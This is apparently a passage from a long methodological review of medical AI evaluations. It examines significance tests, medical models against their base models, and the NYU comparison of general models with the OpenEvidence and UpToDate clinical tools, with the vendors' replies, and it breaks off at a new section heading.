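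The abstract states that MIRA "outperformed physicians". The overall test supports this claim for the four physicians who took part. Each handled about 78 cases if they shared them equally. In that case, a correlation of only 0.02 among each physician's results would raise the p-value from 0.0003 to about 0.02. A second group of six physicians, most still in training, scored 71.1%, which adds some support.

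*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tests AMIE on 302 difficult published cases. Its abstract reports that the right diagnosis was among AMIE's top ten in 59.1% of cases, against 33.6% for unassisted clinicians (p = 0.04), but doesn't name the test. It names McNemar's test for two smaller gaps, between clinicians with and without AMIE's help. On 302 cases, McNemar's test would give the 25.5-point gap a p-value below 0.00001, regardless of how the errors overlapped. The reported 0.04 must come from a different test or unit of analysis, and this unexplained change makes AMIE's lead look weaker than it is.

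### Questions to ask when the test changes

None of these papers contains evidence that its authors tried several tests and kept the smallest p-value. Outsiders can rarely find such evidence, but they can ask whether each change of test has a reason that does not depend on the results.

The best reason for using different significance tests within a paper is that the comparisons use different kinds of score, as with AMIE's diagnoses and ratings. If two comparisons use the same kind of score on the same cases but different tests, the paper should explain why.

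The choice of what to count as one observation matters more than the choice of test. Valid paired tests on the same cases usually give similar p-values, whereas counting replicates as cases can change the p-value enormously. *Human-in-the-Loop Enhances Machine Learning Inference in Intraoperative Optical Coherence Tomography Glioma Imaging* compares human experts with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on images of brain tissue. It handles the choice of observation well, explaining that its 10,000 bootstrap samples are redrawn from the 86 cases and are not thousands of runs of the model.

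Pooling results across prompts can also change the unit of analysis from the question to the individual answer. *Assessing Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering in Portuguese* compares GPT-4o with a Llama model on 148 questions under five prompts. The p-values for the individual prompts range from 0.0017 to 0.0233, and the overall p-value is below 0.0001. An overall test is sound only if it first combines the five results for each question.

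Readers should also check whether a paper applies the same test to its disappointing results. *Med-Diet*, which presents a system for dietary advice, uses a mixed model, a type of regression that allows for related observations. On three rare diseases, its system averaged 3.93 points and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.90, a difference the paper reports as not significant.

Preregistration can show when authors chose their test, as it did for Yao and colleagues' experiment with students and physicians. To check whether another valid test would give the same answer, readers need each model's result on every case. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, readers just need the two discordant counts, which fit in half a line.

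## Experiments that compare medical models with their base models

To isolate the effect of medical training, Jeong and colleagues compared ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which also read images, each with its base model on the same questions. All but one of the language models were built on Llama 2 or Llama 3, so the results apply to an earlier generation of models.

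### How Jeong and colleagues set up the comparison

Thirteen of the text question sets tested medical knowledge: two versions of MedQA, MedMCQA, nine medical subjects from the general exam collection MMLU, and PubMedQA, which has questions about research abstracts. The other eight used clinical notes, which doctors write about patients. Some of these had questions about whether a note showed that the patient had diabetes or asthma, and others had questions about what an abbreviation stood for. The vision-language models had eight sets of questions about images.

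For each model and question set, a program generated ten prompt formats that differed in headings, punctuation and the lettering of the options. The researchers added one more format and combined the eleven with ten sets of three worked examples, which gave up to 110 prompts. They kept the prompt that scored highest on up to 500 practice questions. In a second version, without worked examples, only the format varied. If a medical model's developers had recommended an exact format, as BioMistral's had, the researchers used it and varied only the examples.

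They then compared each pair with a paired bootstrap of 10,000 resamples. The medical model "won" if the 95% interval for its lead lay entirely above zero and "lost" if it lay entirely below. Any other result counted as a tie. They did not correct for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would produce about two wins and two losses in 89 comparisons between equally good models.

The team did not test a model on any exam whose practice questions were part of its medical training. This removed the three Med42 models from all the exam-style comparisons and Clinical-Camel-70B from MedQA. The rule makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes models that had a good chance of beating their base models on those exams.

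### Wins, ties and losses

| Questions | Worked examples | Comparisons | Medical model won | Tie | Medical model lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style | none | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam-style | three | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | none | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | three | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Images | none | 16 | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
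| Images | three | 16 | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |

On exam-style questions, the medical models lost about three to four times as often as they won. BioMistral-7B was the only one with more wins than losses both with and without examples, and its accuracy was low compared with the other models'.

The medical models did better on clinical notes, but two of them, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, account for 13 of the 21 wins when the prompt contained no examples. Both started from a version of Llama 2 70B that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, and both were trained on general conversations as well as medical text. They may have won partly because they had learned to answer questions in the expected form. Jeong and colleagues raise this possibility, which also weakens their statement that the models in each pair differ only in medical training.

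The number of ties depends heavily on the size of the tests. The nine MMLU subjects have between 100 and 310 questions each. If two models disagree on 15% of the questions, a set of 100 gives 80% power only if the true gap is at least about 11 points. Most clinical notes were too long to fit in a prompt with worked examples, so only three sets remained for that part of the experiment. These have between 1,422 and 3,458 questions, and the largest gives the same power for a gap of about 2 points. Their larger size probably explains much of the drop in ties to 16.7%.

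### Losses caused by the form of the answer

In the main results, each model wrote out its answer, and a program checked it for an exact match. Jeong and colleagues also ran every comparison with the models restricted to the option letters, so that no answer could be in the wrong format.

| Exam-style questions | Won | Tie | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, written answer | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
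| No examples, letter only | 16.9% | 68.5% | 14.6% |
| Three examples, written answer | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Three examples, letter only | 11.2% | 74.2% | 14.6% |

More than half of the losses disappeared when the models chose a letter instead of writing an answer. Given three examples, Meditron-7B lost on 10 of the 13 sets when it wrote its answers and on none when it chose a letter. Across the medical models, choosing a letter produced 15 wins and 13 losses without examples, and 10 wins and 13 losses with them. On average, medical training seems to have changed exam knowledge little, while making some models worse at giving an answer that a program could mark.

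The format matters less for the clinical notes. When given three examples and allowed to choose only a letter, the medical models still lost 43.3% of those comparisons and won 33.3%.

### Results after fine-tuning both models

A hospital with its own labelled data might fine-tune a model before using it, and a medical model could be a better starting point even if it does no better before fine-tuning. To test this, Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on each set's practice questions. They tried 15 combinations of settings for each language model and kept the best combination.

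This experiment produced the study's clearest evidence in favour of medical training. On exam-style questions, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons and tied the other 12. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, equivalent to about 20 of MedQA's 1,273 questions. Meditron and BioMedGPT-LM, which come from Llama 2, each won on three of the four question sets. Of the two OpenBioLLM models, which come from the newer Llama 3, one won on two sets and the other on one. The researchers suggest that medical training adds less to a stronger base model, but Clinical-Camel-70B, which also comes from Llama 2, won on neither of its two sets.

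The gain did not extend to clinical notes, where the medical models tied with their base models in 68 of 75 comparisons, won five and lost two. Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, which had most of the earlier wins, tied with Llama 2, their base model, on all eight sets once it had also been trained on the task.

The two fine-tuned vision-language models won one of six comparisons with their base models, tied four and lost one. Med-Flamingo had the one win, scoring 3.5 points higher than its base model on questions about pathology images. Two models and three sets of questions are too few for a general conclusion about medical vision-language models.

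Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned the models by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, which takes less compute. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results.

### How two shortcuts raise the win rate

Developers often use one prompt for every model and publish the scores without a significance test. Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of these shortcuts by repeating the analysis in four ways. They chose the prompt either for each model separately or for the medical model alone, and they decided the winner either by the bootstrap test or by the higher score.

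| Questions, no worked examples | Separate prompts, with test | Medical model's prompt, no test |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style | 9.0% | 74.2% |
| Clinical notes | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| Images | 6.3% | 62.5% |

With both shortcuts, the medical models appear to win most comparisons. However, the two columns can't be compared directly. Without a test there are almost no ties, so two equally good models would each win about half the time, and the second column should be compared with 50%. The 74.2% on exam questions is still a large distortion, but the result for images is 10 wins out of 16, which could easily be due to chance.

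The first version of the study by Jeong and colleagues shows the effect of changing only the prompt while keeping the significance test. With six medical models and no examples in the prompt, the medical models won 5 of 78 exam-style comparisons and lost 30 when each model had its own prompt. When both models had the medical model's prompt, the medical models won 29 and lost 11. With seven medical models and three examples, the same change of prompt raised wins from 11 to 21 of 89 and reduced losses from 34 to 11.

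The best prompts for a medical model and its base model can look almost identical. For one set of MMLU questions, the best prompt for Clinical-Camel-70B put the word "Question" between asterisks and followed it with an equals sign, while the best prompt for Llama 2 70B put hash signs before the word and a colon after it. The instructions were the same, though the worked examples could differ. With three worked examples, Clinical-Camel won none of its 11 comparisons and lost four when each model had its own best prompt. When both models used Clinical-Camel's prompt, it won six and lost none.

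Leaving out the significance test turns every tie into a win or a loss. Without the test, LLaVA-Med's win rate on images, with three examples and separate prompts, rose from 12.5% to 62.5%. Clinical-Camel-70B and OpenBioLLM-8B looked worse than they were on exam questions, because most of their losses without the test were ties.

These figures show how much the shortcuts can affect results, but not whether they inflated any particular published claim, or by how much. A developer who uses one standard prompt for all models may not have tuned it to the medical model, and an untuned prompt could favour either the medical model or its base model.

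### Newer models and MedGemma

Results for newer models are also mixed. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that the same medical training clearly improved the exam results of some of EPFL's six base models and made no detectable difference to others.

MedGemma 27B provides much stronger evidence that adaptation helps. When the EPFL team ran both models on MedQA, MedGemma beat Gemma 3 27B by 10.5 points, or about 134 questions. Even if the two models never missed the same question, McNemar's test would give a p-value below one in a billion, so chance cannot explain the lead.

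But Google had trained MedGemma on MedQA's practice questions, so this test would not have counted under Jeong and colleagues' rule. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both the medical and base models on the practice questions, medical training gave an average advantage of only 1.6 points. Giving Gemma 3 the same exam practice but no other medical training would show how much of MedGemma's gain comes from practice. The lack of any gain on HealthBench also suggests that much of the improvement is specific to exams.

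*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) broadly agrees with Jeong and colleagues' study. In its benchmark of small models, general models tended to beat medical ones on several tasks, especially question answering. The benchmark compares two groups of models, so newer or stronger base models in the general group could explain some of the difference. The paper still supports developing models for particular emergency tasks. It warns that a general model might treat "abdominal pain with guarding" much like non-specific abdominal pain, although the first is a more worrying sign.

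### OpenMedEval and comparisons paired by dataset

The largest recent test of open models provides little evidence about medical adaptation. In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 models on 326,100 multiple-choice questions from 93 datasets. They compared general models with models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, and reported that the reasoning models scored 20 to 40 points higher. The paper mentions only in its review of earlier work that Meditron, BioMistral and OpenBioLLM have not consistently beaten general models.

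It would also be a poor test of those medical models, because 99.9% of the questions are in Chinese. Llama 3.1 405B scored 95.0% on the US exam questions and 52.0% on the Chinese exams. A model adapted with English research articles could fail such a test because of the language, no matter how much medicine it had learned.

Bi and colleagues gave every model the same five worked examples. To check whether this choice mattered, they tried other prompts on 20 models and found that accuracy with a second set of five examples correlated at 0.997 with accuracy using the first. That is reassuring for ranking very different models, but less so for comparing a medical model with its base model. If the 20 models' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap between two models could still shift by about 1.6 points at that correlation. This is as large as the average gain from medical training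 in Jeong and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment.

For this question, the statistical method used by Bi and colleagues is more useful than their results. For each pair of models, they take the difference in accuracy on each dataset and run a paired t-test and a Wilcoxon test on the 93 differences. Each dataset is therefore one observation, and the tests assess whether a lead would carry over to other datasets of the same kind. Jeong and colleagues instead resample questions within each dataset, which assesses whether a lead would carry over to other questions from the same exam.

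Pairing results by dataset can reveal a small but consistent gain that separate tests would miss. Suppose a medical model scores 1 point higher than its base model on each of 13 exam sets. Separate tests might find no significant difference on most of them. But if the two models were equally good and the datasets were independent, the chance that one of them would lead on all 13 would be only 1 in 4,096.

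The method assumes that the datasets are independent, which they often are not. In Bi and colleagues' example, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion parameters beats one with 671 billion by an average of 5.8 points, and the t-test gives a p-value of about 9 in a billion. The smaller model leads on 61 datasets, the larger one on 29, and three are tied. But 32 of the smaller model's wins come from one category, the exams for Chief Physician, the highest grade in the Chinese system. On the remaining 61 datasets, each model leads on 29.

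Bi and colleagues report this concentration and warn against calling the smaller model better in general, but their p-value does not account for it. Treating the benchmark's six exam categories as clusters raises the standard error of the lead from 0.9 points to at least 2.9. The lead is then about two standard errors, which is not significant with only six clusters. Six clusters are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation shows how much the original p-value depends on treating 32 related exams as independent. Jeong and colleagues' exam sets would raise the same problem, since nine of the 13 are subjects from one collection.

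The method also weights datasets equally, so the two English datasets, with 453 questions between them, together count twice as much as a set of 8,330 health claims. To check the effect of this, Bi and colleagues weighted the exam categories by their numbers of questions, and the ranking hardly changed. The choice of weighting could still determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

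### Models trained on hospital records

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from models trained on clinical notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Hernandez, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) found that specialised models with only 345 million parameters substantially outperformed general models prompted with instructions and examples, even when there were few labelled examples for fine-tuning the small models.

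The small models in that comparison had both clinical training and fine-tuning on the task, while the prompted models had neither, so fine-tuning alone could explain much of the small models' lead. General models have also improved greatly since 2023. A second finding from Hernandez and colleagues is more relevant to the value of clinical text. They report that training on it allowed smaller models to match or outperform much larger ones trained on general text.

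*Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier model that was trained only on clinical data and made better predictions on hospital tasks. The paper itself examines how well ClinicLLM, a model trained only on notes from one hospital system, works across different hospitals and groups of patients. A model trained on private records may learn one institution's abbreviations and habits along with its medicine, so its lead over a general model could be smaller at hospitals that didn't supply the notes.

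Private records also make independent reruns harder. Rahman and colleagues chose ClinicLLM partly because they had access to its training data and linked patient information, which they could not get for competing clinical models. Anyone can download BioMistral and compare it with Mistral, but when a hospital keeps its model private, for good privacy reasons, outsiders have only a self-reported result.

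### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in their tasks, model sizes and medical training text. Of these, the training text seems the most likely explanation for their different results.

Most of the medical models in Jeong and colleagues' study were trained mainly on PubMed, the public database of biomedical research. Public collections used to train general models often include the same articles, so further training on them may add little. Hospital notes are mostly private, and they differ from research articles in their abbreviations, jargon and grammatical errors. None of the training collections that Jeong and colleagues list consists of hospital notes. Their study therefore gives good reason to doubt that training on more public medical text helps, but it does not test whether training on private records does.

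The task also matters, and medical training seems to help more when its data match the task. Training on public medical literature gave a small advantage on exam questions after fine-tuning but almost none on clinical notes. MedGemma 1.5's lead over Gemma 3 on MRI scans was likewise on a test that matched its private training data. In Ma and colleagues' study, the training data did not match the task, and BioClinicalBERT was no better than BERT at sorting messages that patients had written in everyday language.

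Size is a weaker explanation, at least between 7 and 70 billion parameters. When Jeong and colleagues' models had no worked examples and could answer only with a letter, the 70B medical models won 7 of 37 exam-style comparisons and lost 6, while the 7B and 8B models won 8 of 52 and lost 7. Hernandez and colleagues' models were at least 20 times smaller than any of these. Specialised training may matter more at that scale, which could make it useful to a hospital that needs a cheap model to run on its own computers.

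A more decisive experiment would train three copies of one base model, each with the same amount of computation: one on additional general text, one on public medical text and one on hospital notes. The researchers would fine-tune all three on the same tasks and test them at a hospital that had supplied none of the notes. Repeating this with a small and a large base model would show whether the result depends on model size.

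### What a rerun leaves uncertain

A search through 110 prompts may still miss a good one. The clearest evidence comes from BioMistral, the most consistent winner in Jeong and colleagues' study. With three examples and separate prompts, it beat its base model, Mistral 7B, on 6 of 13 exam-style sets. When Mistral was given BioMistral's prompt, the two models tied on all 13. If that prompt suited Mistral better than the one selected as its best, the search had missed it. BioMistral's lead without examples is more reliable. It won four sets whether the models had separate prompts or shared BioMistral's, and also when they could answer only with a letter.

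The prompt search was especially unreliable for the MMLU subjects, which had only 11 to 33 practice questions each. With 11 questions, one answer changes the score by 9 points, and many of the 110 prompts are likely to tie or differ only by chance. This adds random variation to the results without systematically favouring either model. The bootstrap does not account for this variation because it resamples only the test questions, so some of the reported wins and losses may be due to chance in the choice of prompt.

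A rerun can also be unfair to the medical model. Jeong and colleagues could not reliably reproduce Meditron's published performance with its developers' prompt, so they searched for another. BioMedGPT-LM's developers had published no prompt for multiple-choice questions, and the model often refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. It lost 12 of 13 exam-style comparisons with three examples in the prompt, but only 3 when it had to choose an answer letter. Its developers might have obtained better free-text answers.

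Showing that two models are equally good takes an equivalence test, not just a tie. Like a non-inferiority test, an equivalence test needs a margin chosen in advance. If the margin is 2 points and two equally good models disagree on 15% of the questions, an equivalence test at the usual 5% level needs about 3,200 questions for 80% power. MedMCQA, with 4,183 questions, is the only one of the 13 exam-style sets that is large enough. Five of the eight image sets have 25 questions each, so two models can tie on one of these sets even if one model is much better than the other.

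Pooling the questions from all nine MMLU subjects would make smaller gaps between models detectable. The 1,871 test questions are enough to detect a gap of about 2.5 points if the models disagree on 15% of them, compared with 11 points for the smallest subject alone.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the models only on questions with a fixed set of answers, and their prompts asked for a choice without written reasoning first. They accept that medical training might help more with open-ended work, such as answering patients' questions or drafting discharge instructions. MedGemma's result on HealthBench is evidence against this for one pair of models, but neither study tested the drafting of hospital documents.

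## Independent tests of clinical AI products and the developers' replies

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI answer doctors' questions by searching medical literature and writing a reply with a language model. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. UpToDate Expert AI, owned by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, costs individuals about $699 a year. In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reported in *Nature Medicine* that three general-purpose models outperformed both products. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. Later that month, a second study found that OpenEvidence outperformed general-purpose models.

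### A claim about two groups of systems

The NYU team released the first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) in December 2025. The team drew 500 random questions from MedQA and 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. They sent the prompts to the general models through APIs and typed them into the two clinical products by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked all the answers.

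| System | MedQA, % right | HealthBench, % of points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 75.2 |

The HealthBench scores use criteria on which physicians had reached consensus, so they are not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

Vishwanath and colleagues compared the systems in pairs and also as two groups. The general models averaged 94.1% on MedQA and the clinical tools 89.0%, with a p-value of 0.056. On HealthBench the averages were 91.7% and 74.8%, with a p-value of 0.023. The group comparisons used Welch's t-test, an unpaired test that allows the groups to have different spreads. Running it on the table's averages for the three general models and two clinical tools reproduces both p-values, so each system counted as one observation, and the 500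 questions were used only to calculate its score.

The system is the right unit of analysis for a claim about general models and clinical tools as categories, but five systems are very few. There are only ten ways to label two of the five as clinical tools, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.1, however large the gap. The five are also not a random sample of their categories.

*Nature Medicine* published the referees' reports and the replies with the article in a *Peer Review File*. One referee called the group tests "fragile at this scale" and objected to drawing conclusions about categories from only two tools and three models. Vishwanath and colleagues agreed, removed every grouped analysis and kept only comparisons between individual systems. They also switched to newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and added a test on real questions from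 doctors.

The revised title, *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, still makes the group claim. It changed mainly because another referee found the word "generalist" confusing. Without the group tests, the article can support the narrower claim that particular general models beat two clinical products.

### Claude and OpenEvidence on the exam questions

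Even the narrower statement does not hold for every pair. In the published version, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2% on MedQA and OpenEvidence 89.6%, or 451 and 448 right answers. Claude's lead could not be significant under an exact McNemar's test, whichever questions each system got right. The p-value would be 0.25 if only one system was right on just three questions, and higher, up to about 0.84, if there were more such questions.

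For the equivalent pair in the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenEvidence, Vishwanath and colleagues report a p-value of 0.52 and call Claude's nine-question lead not significant. Claude missed 43 questions and OpenEvidence missed 52, so their results differed on at most 95 questions, and the uncorrected p-value can't have been above about 0.41. The published 0.52 must include Holm's correction for ten pairs, which the methods section mentions. If the two systems differed on about 50 questions, the 95% interval for Claude's lead would run from −1.0 to +4.6 percentage points, which would include leads that a hospital might care about.

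GPT-5 answered 33 more exam questions correctly than OpenEvidence, a difference with a p-value below 0.0001 after correction. The exam results are strong evidence that GPT-5 and Gemini outperform OpenEvidence, but not that Claude does.

### One hundred questions from doctors at NYU

For the new test, the team took 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU Langone's secure version of GPT during patient care, and removed identifying details. Twelve US physicians rated the replies without knowing which system had produced them. Three of them scored each reply from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and could flag harmful or made-up content. The team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a sixth system.

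| System | Average rating (1 to 4) | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

According to the *Peer Review File*, all significant differences were between the top three and the bottom three, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The second referee thought this test should be the main evidence, and the authors agreed to call HealthBench supplementary.

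The physicians agreed strongly about the systems and weakly about single answers. Kendall's *W* measures how similarly *m* raters rank *k* systems, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(k^3-k)}$$

Here *S* is the sum of squared differences between each system's rank total and the average rank total. The paper reports a *W* of 0.651 with a p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, which matches the p-value calculated from that *W* for 12 raters and six systems. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on each answer beyond chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20.

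Physicians can often disagree about individual answers and still all rate the general models higher on average. The 1,800 ratings come to about 150 per physician, or 25 per physician for each system. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, differences between the six systems' averages would account for only about 6% of the variation in ratings, so two physicians who read the same answer would often give it different marks. But in each physician's averages, the gap between the three general models and the two clinical tools would be almost three standard errors. Each physician would then have a better than 99% chance of rating the general models higher, and probably all 12 would.

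A high *W* also does not mean that the physicians agreed on the best model. If they had all ranked the three general models in the top three, but in random order, and ranked the remaining models at random below them, *W* would still be nearly 0.8.

Other figures in the file make the raters' agreement look stronger than it was. Two raters were within one point of each other 89 to 95% of the time, but on a four-point scale where most marks are 3 or 4, random marks would often be that close. After the team reduced the marks to acceptable or unacceptable, agreement was 0.55 to 0.83 by a measure that assumes chance agreement of 50%, but chance agreement is about 75% if 85% of answers are acceptable.

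### How much evidence 1,800 ratings contain

The 1,800 ratings are not independent, because they come from only 12 physicians and cover 600 replies to 100 questions. A physician who dislikes OpenEvidence's layout, for example, may rate all of its replies lower. If such preferences produce a correlation of 0.05 among the 25 ratings each physician gives a system, the variance of that system's average is 2.2 times what it would be if the ratings were independent.

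The main result holds after this correction. With the same standard deviation of 0.7, Claude's lead of 0.28 points over OpenEvidence is 4.9 standard errors if every rating counts separately and 3.3 after the correction. Counting each physician as one observation, all 12 favoured the same kind of system, which would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000 if the two kinds were equally good. That calculation supports conclusions about other physicians reading replies to the same questions, but not about other questions or doctors elsewhere. According to the later study of OpenEvidence, the 12 came from a single institution.

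Vishwanath and colleagues used a regression with a term for how strict or lenient each rater is overall. That term does not account for questions that suit some systems better than others, or for a rater's preference for particular systems.

### What happened to the refused queries

UpToDate refused 19 of the 100 queries, and its place in the ranking depends on how the team scored those refusals. If each refusal got the lowest mark on every scale and UpToDate's average of 3.17 includes them, its average on the queries it answered would be 3.68, higher than Gemini's.

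The published comparison probably left out the refusals. A blog post, *A bitter lesson for medicine, or a benchmark problem?*, points out that the comparison of all six systems rests on 74 questions, which is about how many would remain after dropping every query that at least one system refused. If so, UpToDate scored lower on the questions it answered, and the refusals did not affect its average. But the comparison then covers only questions that all six systems answered, which may be easier or less risky than the rest.

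Wolters Kluwer objects to treating refusals as a fault. Its chief medical officer argued that declining vague or risky prompts may be safer, and that the study confused clinical quality with answers that merely sound complete, according to The Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots*. The data provide little support for either side. The physicians did not flag significantly more harm in any system (p = 0.55), which might suggest that the other systems could answer safely. But flags were rare, so the test could have missed a real difference, and if the team dropped the refused queries, the test does not cover them. A physician would need to judge which of the 19 queries a careful colleague would have declined to answer.

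### Questions first typed into a GPT system

The queries came from doctors who had chosen to ask a general model. Doctors who use several tools choose among them by task. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article for the publisher JMIR, the Harvard physician Adam Rodman describes using OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If NYU's doctors do the same, their GPT queries contain too few of the questions that OpenEvidence handles best. Doctors may also have phrased their queries in ways that suit a chatbot.

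The test is still useful to a hospital that wants one tool for everything and needs to know how each product handles such queries. But the result covers only the questions that NYU doctors bring to GPT, not all the questions they have.

### Contamination, graders and access

Most of the vendors' scientific objections had already come up in peer review, so the authors had answered many of them before publication.

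**Contamination.** MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general models may have seen the answers in training. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes a LinkedIn post in which OpenEvidence claimed to show other language models recognising benchmark questions. The first version's scores also hint at this. Google's physicians judged 7.4% of MedQA's questions faulty, which would be about 37 in a random 500. GPT-5 missed only 19, so it probably gave the expected answer to at least half of the faulty ones. It may have memorised those answers, although a model can often guess what a faulty question was meant to ask.

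Vishwanath and colleagues reply that the doctors' queries had never been public and produced the same two tiers. This is a good answer for the overall ranking, but it does not show that the exam scores are free of contamination. The clinical products could also have benefited from contamination, since both contain language models.

In the first version of the study by Vishwanath and colleagues, GPT-5 scored highest on HealthBench. OpenAI made the benchmark, the winning model and the grader, GPT-4.1, which the second referee called "epistemic circularity". For the revision, the team replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models they were testing. A majority vote can prevent one model's bias towards its own answers from deciding the grade, but it can't remove a bias that all three share. OpenEvidence also complained that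 the criteria reward style, and gave an example in which it lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header.

A browser adds hidden instructions and formatting that a programming interface does not. Vishwanath and colleagues respond that the clinical tools had no public programming interface, and that doctors have to use them through the browser anyway. The referee suggested matching the answers in length or format, but they declined on the grounds that a rambling answer is a real fault for a busy doctor.

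That defence works only if the raters saw what a doctor would see. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84, and its replies drew 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers in the raters' notes. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, prefers OpenEvidence partly because its layout is designed for clinicians. Copying text from a web page can damage its layout, so the copying may have lowered the clarity score.

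The timing of the tests also favoured the general models on the exam and HealthBench. The team tested the new general models in February 2026 but reused some of the clinical tools' answers from September to November 2025. For the doctors' queries, it tested every system again in February.

### The vendors' replies and OpenEvidence's exam claim

Besides criticising the methods, OpenEvidence wrote to the journal's editors to ask for a retraction and a public apology, and alleged a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest". The company said the authors had asked for programmatic access to OpenEvidence to power a competing product at NYU, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. The senior author, Eric Oermann, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. The paper's first version lists consulting for Google, which makes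 Gemini, among Oermann's disclosures.

Outsiders cannot verify OpenEvidence's account of the request. If it is accurate, readers should have been told about the request. It could explain why the team had to copy answers out of a browser, but it would not explain why 12 physicians who could not see the systems' names preferred the general models.

UpToDate criticised the "limited, non-reproducible sample" and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. The first complaint is fair, because the NYU team released its rating scale and sample questions but not the full set of queries, so OpenEvidence and UpToDate cannot rerun the test. Earlier in 2026, a paper in *Nature Health* found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. Its cases were released, so OpenAI could rerun them. OpenAI reported that the errors came from only two clinical scenarios, with about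 85% from one of them, and that the model usually asked for more information when allowed to. Kucharski notes that a group at Macquarie University soon made a similar argument.

OpenEvidence's complaint about exam questions is awkward for the company because it announced in 2025 that it had built the first AI to score 100% on the US Medical Licensing Examination. Kucharski asks whether the company would have called the exam unrepresentative if its product had done badly. The 89.6% that Vishwanath and colleagues report on MedQA does not contradict the company's claim, although they present it as falling short. MedQA only imitates the licensing exam, and its faulty questions make a perfect score unlikely for a system that has not seen the answer key. OpenEvidence reported the 100% itself, on public exam material, so its argument about contamination applies equally to that score.

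### Specialist systems ahead on consultation cases

One referee asked Vishwanath and colleagues to discuss a benchmark on which a specialised system had narrowly beaten the general models. That benchmark, from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), uses 100 written consultations in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A system loses points for recommending harmful actions and for omitting necessary ones.

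The word "narrowly" overstates the first version's lead. The retrieval system LiSA 1.0 scored highest for completeness, at 67.1%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for safety, at 69.5%. LiSA and four general models did not differ significantly in the number of cases with a severe error.

The 2026 version makes the stronger claim that four clinical retrieval systems outperform four leading general models (the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best open model). The general models were selected by their scores on the same cases, which gives them a slight advantage, so the selection does not explain the clinical systems' lead.

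The grader probably does not explain the result either. Wu and colleagues used Google models to match each answer to the specialists' list, and they acknowledge that such graders might be biased toward answers from general models. That bias would have put the winners at a disadvantage. The grader also agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

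To test for contamination, the team built two systems that cheated deliberately. The team had made 30% of the cases public, and it gave one model those cases with their answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones. None of the tested models showed that pattern.

Wu and colleagues also made ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 items. Results for variants of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so the 1,100 items carry about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole cases, which correctly accounts for this correlation.

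General models performed best with detailed instructions, while many of the clinical systems performed better without them, probably because their developers had already built such instructions in. A comparison with carefully prompted general models may therefore understate the benefit of a clinical product to a doctor who types a bare question.

Wu and colleagues had to ask companies for programmatic access to their clinical systems. A vendor that expects a bad result can refuse, so the systems in such a test may be better than the average system on the market. Several authors, including Rodman, consult for Google or Google DeepMind, whose models lost in the comparison.

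### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' questions

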